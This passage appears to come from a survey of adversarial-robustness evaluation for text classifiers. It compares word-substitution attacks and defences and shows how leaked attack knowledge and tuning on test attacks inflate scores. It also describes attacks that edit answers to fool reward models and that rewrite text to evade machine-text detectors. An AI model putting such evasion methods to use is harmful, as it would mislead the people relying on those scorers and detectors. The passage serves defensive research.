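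A substitute from outside the table breaks this calculation. Its replacement set may share no words with the original word's, which makes the overlap zero and $q_X$ 1, leaving no guarantee. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews for BERT with the table known. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SAFER kept 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler, but the drop can't be attributed solely to not knowing the attacker's list, because the benchmark also removed the vote.

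The other two defences work on embeddings. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, introduced DNE, and Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, introduced ASCC. Both replace the embedding of a word $x_i$ with a weighted average of the embeddings of the word and its listed synonyms:

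$$\hat{v}(x_i) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th entry in the synonym list for $x_i$, which includes $x_i$ itself. For "perfect", the average might be 20% "perfect", 70% "spotless" and 10% "flawless". The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the synonyms. DNE and ASCC keep the embedding inside this hull but can move it as far as the farthest synonym, whereas FreeLB can move it in any direction up to a fixed distance.

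DNE draws the mixture weights at random, then takes gradient steps to increase the loss. It also includes synonyms of synonyms, with smaller weights, and averages the model's predictions over several random mixtures at test time. ASCC uses gradients to search for the weights that most increase the loss, and it penalizes spreading the weight over many words so that the mixture stays close to a real substitution. Both methods are perturbation-based, but unlike FreeLB, they use the attacker's synonym list.

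In their original tests, both teams took their synonyms from the same list as an earlier genetic-algorithm attack, then tested against that attack. Dong and colleagues also compared ASCC directly with perturbation-based training that had no list. On IMDB, using an LSTM (an older type of network than BERT), accuracy under the genetic attack was 79.0% for ASCC and 20.1% for perturbation-based training. They had tried several perturbation sizes for the latter and reported the best result. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, where the defense and the attack used separate lists, ASCC scored below FreeLB under TextFooler on both datasets. The two papers used different models and attacks, so this reversal alone can't show what the list contributed.

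### What the list was worth

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the synonym list by retraining the three defences on AG News with the attackers' synonyms and keeping the attacks the same.

| Defence | TextFooler: separate list | Attackers' list | Gain | TextBugger: separate list | Attackers' list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 14.8 | 41.2 | 55.4 | 14.2 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | 16.2 | 28.2 | 42.2 | 14.0 |
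| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | 10.8 | 37.0 | 44.2 | 7.2 |
| FreeLB (no list) | 31.6 | – | – | 32.9 | – | – |

Under TextFooler, DNE scored 2.9 points below FreeLB with separate synonym lists and 13.3 above it with a shared list. ASCC went from 3.4 below to 7.4 above, and SAFER went from level to 15 above. With 1,000 test items per score, the standard error of a difference between two defences is about 2 points, so chance could explain the small deficits with separate lists but can't easily explain the leads with a shared list. FreeLB therefore appears to do about as well as the three list-based defences when the lists are separate, but worse than all of them when the list is shared.

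None of the three runs the attack's search during training, so the gain comes from the third information level, the substitution list, without the fourth. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points in each case, so the gain doesn't come from better classifiers in general either.

The measured gain may understate or overstate the benefit of knowing the attackers' list. The separate lists already shared many swaps, so the experiment compares full knowledge with partial knowledge, and a list with no overlap would probably have made the gain larger. But the attackers' list was probably also better. Plain GloVe vectors put words that occur in similar contexts close together, including antonyms such as "good" and "bad". A defence that trains on such pairs learns to ignore differences that matter. Part of the gain may therefore come from cleaner synonyms rather than from matching the attacker. A third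 list, as clean as the attackers' but built independently, would separate these explanations. The slight fall in clean accuracy is weak evidence against the quality explanation, because better synonyms should have helped on ordinary text too.

The experiment also covers only AG News. On IMDB, SAFER beat FreeLB by 10 to 17 points even with a separate synonym list, so a defence can still work well when its list differs from the attacker's. Li and colleagues attribute SAFER's strength on IMDB to its averaging over many copies.

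### Augmentation kept its advantage

ADA appears in the main tables, although by the benchmark's own logic it had more information than any other defense. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ADA needs to know the specific attack to generate its training examples. Those examples therefore gave ADA the swaps that the rule withheld from DNE, ASCC and SAFER. The benchmark includes no version of ADA that ran the attack with the defenders' synonym list, which would have limited it to the same synonyms as the other defenses.

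Against FreeLB, the results split by dataset:

| ADA's lead over FreeLB (points) | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | +7.0 | +10.4 | −1.0 |
| IMDB | −10.4 | −6.8 | −14.3 |

ADA's losses on IMDB are easier to interpret than its wins on AG News. Extra information about the test attack can only have helped ADA, so it would presumably have been even further behind on IMDB in a fair comparison. The table doesn't show whether ADA would still have won on AG News without that information.

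Text length probably explains much of the split. Before the similarity check, the benchmark's limits still allow about $10^{33}$ altered versions of an average AG News item and more than $10^{61}$ of an average IMDB review. ADA trains on only a few of these, and the fraction shrinks as the text gets longer. FreeLB doesn't need to sample combinations of words, because each gradient step shifts every word of the review at once.

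On both datasets, ADA compared more favorably with FreeLB under the two attacks that use the synonym list than under BERT-Attack. If TextFooler produced ADA's training examples and BERT-Attack is treated as the held-out attack, the seen-attack advantage is 8.0 points on AG News and 3.9 on IMDB. But Li and colleagues don't specify which attack produced the examples. They may have trained a separate model for each attack, as many papers do, in which case all three attacks were seen in training and the calculation is meaningless.

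### Tuning as a second source of information

On AG News, FreeLB gained 15.3 points under TextFooler when Li and colleagues raised its norm limit from 0.01 to 1, about as much as DNE and SAFER gained from using the attackers' synonym list. ADA leads FreeLB under TextFooler at the limit of 0.01, where FreeLB's scores nearly match those in the main table. With the limit at 1, FreeLB would lead, 45.8% to 38.6%.

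Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as typical of FreeLB, but its developers used 0.6 for sentences from film reviews. The right value can differ between datasets, so 0.6 might not suit AG News. Still, the main table may understate how well FreeLB can perform at its published settings, and ADA's win on AG News looks fragile.

Li and colleagues also tried the same limits with PGD-K:

| Norm limit | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack | PGD-K: TextFooler | PGD-K: BERT-Attack |
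|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.5 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| 0.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| None | 45.8 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 |

The last two rows are identical because each gradient step has a fixed length $\alpha$, so $t$ steps can move the perturbation at most $t\alpha$ from where it started. A limit beyond that distance has no effect, and the number of steps then determines how far the search can go. FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the limit and with more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

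Whether the choice of 30 steps counts as leakage depends on how Li and colleagues made it. They write that they tuned all settings on a randomly chosen development set, but they do not name the measure they used. Their sweep over step counts suggests it was accuracy under attack, which was highest at 30 steps, while clean accuracy peaked at 5. The sweep used the same three attacks as the benchmark's test.

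The released code contains no other explanation. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) lists the code's defaults for perturbation-based training as 5 steps of 0.03, a random start of size 0.05 and a norm limit of 1. The start and steps together can reach a distance of at most 0.2, so the limit has no effect, and 5 steps is the setting that suits clean accuracy. The most natural reading is that Li and colleagues picked 30 because it worked best against the test attacks, though on development texts rather than the test items.

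If so, FreeLB++ also used information about the whole attack. It used far less than ADA did, one number per dataset rather than a large set of worked examples, but changing that number can still add many points. FreeLB's developers chose the original setting for clean accuracy, so almost anyone who tuned it for robustness would have made the method more robust.

The PGD-K columns suggest that very little of the improvement depended on knowing these particular attacks. A developer who had only BERT-Attack would have chosen a limit of 1 or none, and would have scored 45.2% under TextFooler without running it. FreeLB, however, does best under BERT-Attack with a limit of 0.01, which is its worst limit under TextFooler. On AG News, FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by 19.9 points under TextFooler and 23.0 under TextBugger but lost by 2.1 under BERT-Attack, as one would expect from settings that suit the list-based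 attacks. The choice of tuning attack could therefore have decided the ranking on that dataset. On IMDB, FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by 15.9 to 20.0 points under all three attacks, so most of that gain looks like general robustness.

### How later papers applied the rule

Li and colleagues recommended that future work report results on the assumption that the defender cannot access the attacker's synonym list. Later papers followed this rule, mostly by leaving out defences that use the list. They also took up the looser perturbations. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, started from the finding that removing the norm limit and adding search steps helps. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) questions the small perturbations produced by the three-step defaults of FreeLB,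 TA-VAT and InfoBERT.

Yang, Liu and He (2024) adopt the rule most clearly, in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They cite the drop that Li and colleagues found when lists don't match, and compare their method, FAT, only with defences that use no synonyms. FAT perturbs embeddings with one gradient step where PGD takes several, because they found that single-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign on over 90% of dimensions. It starts each perturbation in the direction it found for the same text in the previous epoch. An epoch needs two gradient computations per text with one step and six with five steps, so FAT can run for 30 epochs in the time that five-step PGD takes for 10.

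FAT follows the rule about synonym lists, but Yang and colleagues published sweeps over perturbation size and number of epochs that score each setting by accuracy under TextFooler, one of their test attacks. They mention no development set separate from the test items. Their results can be used to compare FAT's lead under TextFooler with its lead under attacks not used in these sweeps. The strongest rival in most of their tests was Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling to zero. The table uses the BERT results from Yang, Liu and He (2025), *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, including those added in a later version of the paper.

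| Attack | IMDB: FAT | IMDB: Flooding-X | FAT's lead on IMDB | FAT's lead on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (used in the sweeps) | 70.8 | 40.5 | +30.3 | +19.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 55.1 | 32.3 | +22.8 | +20.6 |
| TextBugger | 75.0 | 62.3 | +12.7 | +1.4 |
| GBDA (uses the model's gradients) | 46.8 | 40.0 | +6.8 | +10.2 |
| MAYA (also rephrases sentences) | 8.8 | 9.3 | −0.5 | not tested |

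On IMDB, FAT's lead is largest under the attack that Yang and colleagues used for tuning, and it disappears under MAYA, the attack least like it. However, both defences score so low under MAYA that neither could have led by much. On AG News, FAT's lead is as large under BERT-Attack as under TextFooler. Tuning may have added to FAT's lead, but it can't explain all of it.

The two sweeps also differ in how much they could have leaked about the test attack. Perturbation size hardly mattered between 0.1 and 0.4, and FAT beat every rival even at the worst size tested, so choosing the best one gained little. The number of epochs mattered a great deal. Under TextFooler on IMDB, FAT scored 37.8% after 10 epochs, below Flooding-X, and 70.8% after 30. Clean accuracy settles within a few epochs, so only a developer who attacked the model would have known to keep training. The rivals' scores were taken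 from an earlier paper, after 10 epochs of training. When Yang and colleagues trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, it came close to FAT but took about three times as much computation. FAT's advantage over PGD is therefore more in efficiency than in attainable robustness.

The 2025 version also includes a comparison that the rule would normally exclude. Yang and colleagues trained ASCC with its original synonyms on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and tested it on IMDB:

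| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCC, with its list | 51.9 | 48.1 | 53.3 |
| FAT, no list | 74.4 | 55.1 | 76.8 |

ASCC's synonym list and TextFooler's both come from counter-fitted vectors, yet ASCC lost to FAT by 22.5 points under TextFooler. It lost by only 7.0 points under BERT-Attack, for which its list was less relevant. If the list had given ASCC an advantage, the gap should have been smaller under TextFooler. The comparison is uneven because Yang and colleagues kept ASCC's original settings, which its developers had worked out mainly on much smaller networks, while FAT's settings had been checked against TextFooler. Still, it shows that a good list can't make up for a weaker training method.

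Wang and Lin's benchmark extends Li and colleagues' to six datasets and admits only defences that need no synonyms. Perturbation-based training did poorly on it. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.6% on SST2 and from 3.9% to 6.7% on MR, two sets of sentences from film reviews, whereas it had gained 12.5 points on AG News in Li and colleagues' main table. Wang and Lin ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings instead of Li and colleagues' limits, and trained FreeLB with the code's 5 steps, so the smaller gains could come from stronger attacks, weaker training settings or the different texts.

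The best scores in their benchmark came from their own method, which changes how confident the model becomes during training and reached 43.3% on SST2. They set its main parameter, temperature, to 10 after checking it on adversarial examples, and they show how its average loss of accuracy under the two test attacks varies with temperature. They left the competing perturbation-based methods at their default settings. The FAT experiments had the same imbalance. The rule kept the attacker's synonyms out of training, but the test attacks still informed the tuning of the favoured method.

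All of these measurements come from models with at most 567 million parameters, which are very small by present standards. FAT's developers and Wang and Lin excluded defences that need to know the attack, so neither group tested augmentation. Their results compare perturbation-based methods with other defences that use no synonyms, but add no evidence to Li and colleagues' comparison between FreeLB and ADA.

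## Separating the word list from the search

In the 2021 benchmark, defences that never ran an attack gained 11 to 16 points under TextFooler from using the attackers' synonym list. Augmentation with the test attack reveals both the list and the results of the search, so either could explain its lead over perturbation-based training. Two other papers from 2021 help separate these explanations. Ivgi and Berant kept the list fixed and varied the search, and Yoo and Qi did the reverse.

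### One list, several searches

Ivgi and Berant allowed every attack the same edits, in training and in the test. The swaps came from one synonym dictionary, with stricter meaning filters than TextFooler's, and an attack could change at most one word in ten. Besides IMDB and SST2, they used BoolQ, which has 16,000 yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and there the attack edits the paragraph. They tested with both TextFooler's search and their own best-first search, with a limit of 2,000 queries, and counted an answer as robust only if both failed.

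They also trained models on random samples from this space, drawing between 1 and 12 altered versions of each training text without running the model. These samples are the informative control because they use the attacker's word list and limits but contain no information about which swaps fool a model or which words a search visits first. If training on examples found by search works no better than training on random ones, the search has added no benefit.

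| Training | SST2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time (SST2 / IMDB / BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8 / 1.8 / 3.9 |
| Offline, 1 random sample | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 1.9 / 1.5 / 2.1 |
| Offline, 4 random samples | 83.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 3.8 / 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Offline, 8 random samples | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 5.4 / 8.0 / 9.3 |
| Offline, 12 random samples | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 6.3 / 11.5 / 13.2 |
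| Offline, TextFooler's search | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 3.0 / 56.1 / 8.6 |
| Offline, best-first search | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 5.4 / 60.0 / 63.2 |
| Online, random search | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 14.8 / 249.3 / 280.4 |
| Online, TextFooler's search | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 3.9 / 58.0 / 28.1 |
| Online, best-first search | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 21.1 / 270.7 / 215.9 |

The scores are accuracy under attack in per cent, and the training times are multiples of ordinary training.

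On IMDB, four to eight random samples per review beat offline augmentation with either search, in roughly a tenth of the training time. But on BoolQ, eight samples took slightly longer than TextFooler's search and scored about the same, though they came within a point of best-first search in about a seventh of the time. There was no saving on SST2, where sentences average nine words and have only about 28 permitted versions each, so there is little to search.

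The comparison also sets several random samples against a single adversarial example. With one example each, best-first search was ahead of random sampling by 1.1 points on SST2, 4.0 on IMDB and 10.1 on BoolQ. An example found by search therefore helps more than a random one, and random sampling makes up the difference by using more examples. The larger training sets also mean more training steps, since every model trained for three epochs. Ivgi and Berant report no model that trained equally long on unaltered text, so some of the gain from random samples could come from longer training.

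Even so, a defender can get much of the benefit with the word list alone. Twelve random samples per text achieved 77% of the gain of the best online method on SST2, 50% on IMDB and 70% on BoolQ. The experiment can't show how much of this depended on having the attacker's own list, because nobody trained a model on random swaps from another good synonym dictionary. Those swaps might have helped nearly as much.

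Online augmentation with random search adds feedback from the model. It draws 1,000 altered versions of each text and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. This did slightly better than TextFooler's search on all three datasets, so an organised search isn't needed to benefit from feedback. Best-first search added another 10 points on IMDB, where the search space is largest.

Ivgi and Berant also tested the models under each search separately, and under a genetic algorithm that none of them had trained on. The genetic algorithm ran in the same space as the others. These are the IMDB results for online augmentation:

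| Search used in training | Random | TextFooler | Best-first | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 70.2 | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| Random | 87.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| TextFooler | 81.1 | 84.2 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| Best-first | 87.0 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 81.9 |

Training with best-first search added 29.1 points under that search and 27.8 under the genetic algorithm, which was about as strong as best-first search against the undefended model. On BoolQ the gains were 18.8 and 18.3. Almost all of the benefit carried over to a search not used in training, as long as the word list stayed the same.

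Knowing the search sometimes mattered. On IMDB, the model trained with TextFooler's search scored 7.8 points higher than the one trained with random search when attacked by TextFooler, and 5.9 points lower when attacked by random search. The two models used identical word lists, and each had seen one of the two searches in training, so this 13.7-point swing combines two advantages of about 7 points each from having seen the attack. On BoolQ the same swing was only 0.3 points. Ivgi and Berant trained most of the online models on these two datasets only once because of the compute required, so the IMDB figure is uncertain too.

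Results from attack research support the same conclusion. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) found that simple heuristics that don't query the model when picking nearest neighbours still succeed often within TextAttack's usual constraints, using about a tenth of the queries. If attacks can succeed with so little search, a defender presumably gains little from knowing how the search works.

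### Why FreeLB was not a matched rival

Ivgi and Berant conclude that search-based augmentation "dramatically" outperforms FreeLB. The online results support this, but every augmented model trained on swaps from the exact space the test used, under the same limit of one word in ten. FreeLB was trained without the word list or the limit.

Given that handicap, FreeLB did well on IMDB. Its 62.5% beat every offline method, although its lead over eight random samples is within the variation between training runs. It trailed twelve random samples by 2.1 points on SST2 and 7.2 on BoolQ. Ivgi and Berant ran it without a norm limit, and used four steps of 0.2 on IMDB and BoolQ. Those settings allow much larger perturbations than the limit of 0.01 that the 2021 benchmark treated as typical.

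A matched comparison would use a method that perturbs embeddings but keeps them among the attacker's synonyms, as DNE and ASCC do. Ivgi and Berant left DNE out, arguing that such methods work poorly with models that split words into pieces. But in the 2021 benchmark, BERT trained with DNE clearly beat FreeLB when DNE had the attackers' list. Training time wasn't matched either, and the later experiments with FAT suggest that perturbation-based training can benefit from extra epochs.

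### One search, two lists

Yoo and Qi built two versions of their attack, A2T and A2T-MLM, which rank words the same way and apply the same filters. A2T takes its substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, while A2T-MLM masks the word and uses BERT's predictions to replace it. Any difference in results between training on one and training on the other therefore comes from the source of the substitutes.

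The difference was largest on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Training BERT on A2T cut A2T's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%, but cut A2T-MLM's only from 77.9% to 76.7%. Training on A2T-MLM cut A2T-MLM's success rate to 37.1%, but A2T's only to 47.2%.

Yoo and Qi also trained models on back-translated texts, made by translating the originals into German and back. Back-translation uses no information about either attack, so it can serve as the uninformed defence in the seen-attack advantage. The table shows how many points further each attack-trained BERT lowers the attack success rate than back-translation does.

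| Dataset | A2T training: lead under A2T | Lead under A2T-MLM | Advantage | A2T-MLM training: lead under A2T-MLM | Lead under A2T | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 6.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| Yelp | 12.5 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 3.0 | 15.9 |
| IMDB | 20.4 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 20.5 | −1.4 | 21.9 |
| SNLI | 32.7 | 0.6 | 32.1 | 40.2 | 1.1 | 39.1 |

All eight advantages are positive, and in most cases the lead over back-translation nearly disappears when the word list changes. The datasets also rank in the same order for both attacks. That order partly follows the number of adversarial examples, from about 1,700 per epoch on MR to 110,000 on SNLI, as expected if more examples expose more of the list. But IMDB and Yelp rank in the opposite order to their numbers of examples, and IMDB's longer reviews may matter too.

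Back-translation is a better baseline here than SSMBA, the other attack-free method tested, because SSMBA's replacement words happen to come close to A2T-MLM's list. Both methods fill masked words with a language model's predictions. On IMDB, training with SSMBA lowered A2T-MLM's success rate to 59.6%, slightly below the 61.7% achieved by training on A2T.

TextFooler and BAE, published attacks used in the same paper, provide a second test. Like A2T and A2T-MLM, they share a search and filters but differ in where they get replacement words. TextFooler uses word vectors, and BAE uses BERT's guesses. On IMDB, the BERT trained on A2T beat the one trained on A2T-MLM by 22.2 points under TextFooler but by only 5.7 under BAE. For both BERT and RoBERTa on all four datasets, switching from BAE to TextFooler shifts the comparison in favor of the A2T-trained model, by between 4 and 17 points. Knowing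 the word list therefore still helps when the search and filters change. The shifts are smaller than under the training attacks, possibly because TextFooler succeeds more than 90% of the time on some datasets, which leaves little room for differences.

Training on an attack also gave some protection that depended little on its word list. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet and PSO takes them from HowNet, two hand-built databases that neither A2T nor A2T-MLM uses. On IMDB, training BERT on A2T cut PWWS's success rate from 87.5% to 70.9%. Across the four published attacks, both models and all four datasets, training on A2T or A2T-MLM lowered the success rate in 59 of 64 comparisons. The worst exception was on Yelp, where A2T-MLM training raised TextFooler's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%.

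### Adding embedding perturbations to the comparison

Yoo and Qi did not include a perturbation-based defence. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with two such defences, using a small version of BERT. The better of the two was PGD-AT, which takes three gradient steps on the embeddings. They conclude that augmenting with attacks makes models more robust than perturbing embeddings does. Their explanation is that only augmentation can match the attack used in the test, but their attack success rates fit that explanation poorly.

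| Test attack | Undefended (MR / IMDB) | A2T training | Back-translation | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 33.8 / 59.5 | 27.6 / 51.1 | 30.4 / 36.4 | 20.9 / 43.0 |
| TextFooler | 82.1 / 80.6 | 77.9 / 86.5 | 72.8 / 45.9 | 87.8 / 94.7 |
| BAE | 52.1 / 68.8 | 44.1 / 65.0 | 47.1 / 41.4 | 52.9 / 61.0 |
| PSO | 79.8 / 46.4 | 75.0 / 35.3 | 75.6 / 42.8 | 80.7 / 66.2 |

PGD-AT beat A2T training under the A2T attack on both datasets, but lost to it in five of the six comparisons under other attacks. If matching the test attack were the reason for A2T training's gains, it should have done best under A2T. Its seen-attack advantage over PGD-AT is negative for every held-out attack. On IMDB, back-translation had the lowest average attack success rate of all the defences, even though it doesn't use an attack that could match the test attack.

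The way each attack searches for words to change may explain the oddity. A2T ranks words by the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, and PGD-AT trains the model so that moving along that gradient has little effect on the loss. A2T would then pick the wrong words. TextFooler ranks words without gradients, and PGD-AT made the model more vulnerable to it. If this explanation is right, a gradient-guided test attack favours perturbation-based training, just as a shared word list favours augmentation. Altinisik and colleagues didn't test this.

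Their A2T results are also much weaker than Yoo and Qi's. Training on A2T lowered that attack's success rate on IMDB by 8.4 points, compared with 30.2 points in the original. The smaller model may be part of the reason. PGD-AT could move embeddings by only 0.003, which is small given how much it helped to allow larger perturbations in the 2021 benchmark.

### One search, several kinds of edit

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) repeats the idea with newer and larger models that score texts instead of sorting them into classes. One kind is the reward model, which rates a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. An attack succeeds if it edits a rejected answer so that the reward model scores it above the good one.

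All three of their editing attacks use the same beam search, which tries 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. They differ only in the edits: simple changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by the model's gradients (HotFlip), or a language model's guesses at masked words. Training uses none of this search. Each training text gets a single round of edits, and the model learns not to score the edited version higher. Almost every attack succeeds eventually with so large a budget, so the average number of edits an attack needs is the more telling measure. These are the results for a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B:

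| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Masked-word guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 |
| On simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71 |
| On HotFlip edits | 226 | 258 | 76 |
| On embedding perturbations (PGD) | 148 | 123 | 66 |

Training on simple edits put the model 108 edits ahead of PGD under simple edits, 53 ahead under HotFlip and about 6 ahead under masked-word guesses. HotFlip training also led PGD under all three attacks, and both leads shrank as the edits became less familiar. For retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query, the ranking depended on the test. HotFlip training beat PGD under HotFlip but lost to it under the other two attacks.

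Neither training on simple edits nor PGD helped much when the attack inserted a whole unrelated sentence. Against rerankers, which reorder search results, the attack succeeded 21.1% of the time after ordinary training, 23.0% after training on simple edits and 20.1% after PGD. Training on inserted sentences reduced the rate to 0.2%. Tamber and colleagues call sentence insertion a blind spot of current adversarial training.

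### Detectors of machine-written text

The broadest recent comparison is *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies detectors of machine-written text. An attacker tries to fool these detectors by altering the text so that it passes as human. The paper tests eleven defences against sixteen perturbations and attacks, one of them in two variants. Nearly all the defences used the same base detector, with 279 million parameters, and a fifth of the machine-written training texts. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for seven of the defences and marks as "seen" the attacks used in each defence's training.

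| Defence | Trained on | Mixed Edit | Paraphrasing | TextFooler | GREATER-A | Mean of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 96.6 | 45.2 |
| EP | Mixed Edit | 4.6 (seen) | 54.7 | 70.8 | 87.1 | 37.5 |
| PP | Paraphrasing | 32.3 | 6.3 (seen) | 70.0 | 84.3 | 35.9 |
| RADAR | A paraphraser | 18.8 | 2.1 (seen) | 14.5 | 71.0 | 18.6 |
| CERT-ED | Random deletions | 16.7 | 32.1 | 11.1 | 62.2 | 15.7 |
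| GREATER-D | GREATER-A | 8.9 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 46.1 (seen) | 5.5 |
| VAT | Embedding perturbations | 33.2 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| TAVAT | Embedding perturbations | 37.5 | 65.9 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 48.3 |

Mixed Edit alters text with look-alike characters, invisible formatting marks and unusual capitalization. The Paraphrasing attack uses the DIPPER model to rewrite and reorder sentences. RADAR trains against a similar paraphraser.

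EP and PP are plain augmentation with one attack each, and their scores depend heavily on whether the test uses that attack. EP led VAT by 28.6 points under Mixed Edit and by an average of 4.0 over the other sixteen tests, a seen-attack advantage of about 25 points. PP led VAT by 61.7 points under Paraphrasing and by 3.6 elsewhere, an advantage of 58. On a benchmark with only the Paraphrasing attack, PP would have looked like a near-solution, even though it hardly helped against TextFooler.

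GREATER-D, the defence that Li, Zhang and colleagues propose, had an advantage of only about 6 points on the same calculation. It led VAT by 43 points under the attack it was trained on and by an average of 37 under the others. Attacks succeeded least often against GREATER-D in all but three tests. In two of those, another defence had trained on the test attack or a closely related one, and in the third, the attack hardly fooled any detector.

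GREATER-D is also augmentation, because it trains on finished texts, but its attack, GREATER-A, has no fixed word list. The attack works on a stand-in for the detector. It picks out the most important tokens, shifts their embeddings by a gradient step and converts the shifted embeddings back into candidate words. It then swaps words in one at a time until the text fools the detector, and undoes any unnecessary swaps. With no short list to memorise, the detector may have had to learn something more general.

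Updating the attack during training also helped. When GREATER-A and the detector trained together, the success rate of the unseen Paraphrasing attack fell to 3.5% after six epochs, but with static adversarial texts it stopped at 34.1%. This agrees with Ivgi and Berant's finding that online augmentation beats offline. A search that adapts to the current model can add robustness to attacks well beyond the one used in training, which is a different benefit from knowing the test attack.

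The size of GREATER-D's lead should be treated with some caution. Li, Zhang and colleagues mention label smoothing, which makes a model less confident, only for their own detector. They ran the rival defences with the settings from those defences' original papers. The attack success rate is also measured only on machine-written texts, so a detector that labelled everything machine-written would score zero, the best possible result. The robustness comparison leaves out how often each defence mistook human writing for machine writing.

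That last concern was justified when training data is scarce. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, retrained GREATER-D on a few dozen to a few hundred labelled texts. With 32 texts on RAID, a hard detection benchmark, its accuracy was 53.9% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 65.9. A detector that called every text machine-written would score 50% and 66.7. With 64 texts on RAID, GREATER-D and RADAR both dropped close to chance under Humanize, an attack that rewrites a text to sound more human.

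Duan and colleagues' own detector, REACT, resisted Humanize much better. But REACT trains on texts that a language model has rewritten to sound more human, so this test attack closely resembles its training attack. Across four attacks, including Humanize, the average attack success rate against REACT was 3.7 points lower than against the best rival in each setting.

Changing the paraphraser is a more direct check. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) trained detectors on DIPPER's paraphrases and tested them on GPT-5.1's paraphrases, which were not in the training data. Performance fell, but these detectors still ranked a random positive example above a random negative one more than 94% of the time, and they did better than detectors trained without paraphrases.

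## Test examples fixed in advance or drawn from the training sources

The way researchers build a test can let a model score well without having become any harder to attack. They may attack one model, save the altered texts and reuse them on every other model, or they may take training and test examples from the same collection. The effect is similar to that in the cases above, where information about the test attack reached a defence through its training examples or settings.

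### Fixed test sets and regenerated attacks

Researchers can test models on a fixed test set, which contains adversarial examples made once against one model and reused for all the others, or with a regenerated attack, which they run again against each model. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, found both practices in published work on text. Some researchers hadn't reported which one they used, and Si and colleagues had to email them to find out.

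To measure the difference, they trained BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, attacked it with TextFooler and saved the results as a fixed test set. They then trained BERT twice more on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. None of the models had any defence. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| Model | SST-2: fixed examples | SST-2: attack rerun | IMDB: fixed examples | IMDB: attack rerun |
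|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 5.66 | 5.66 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| New seed | 45.36 | 3.46 | 76.64 | 1.64 |
| Another new seed | 45.80 | 2.97 | 76.23 | 2.46 |

Retraining with a new seed raised the score on fixed examples by about 40 points on SST-2 and 73 on IMDB, a larger gain than almost any defence achieves. When TextFooler attacked the new models directly, they were as vulnerable as the original. The gap between scores on fixed examples and scores under a direct attack was smaller with PWWS, the WordNet-based attack, but still large. On IMDB, the retrained models scored 66% and 70% on fixed PWWS examples and 30% and 26% when the attack was rerun.

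This happens because an attack searches for the mistakes of one model. TextFooler stops as soon as that model's label flips, so many of its examples probably lie just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. Retraining shifts the boundary slightly, which is enough to put many of those texts back on the correct side. The new model has its own weak points, but the fixed set has no examples aimed at them.

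Text length probably explains why the effect was larger on IMDB. A long review allows many combinations of word swaps, and the search can end on one that exploits a quirk of the model under attack. A nine-word sentence may have only one word worth changing, and that change is likely to mislead other models too.

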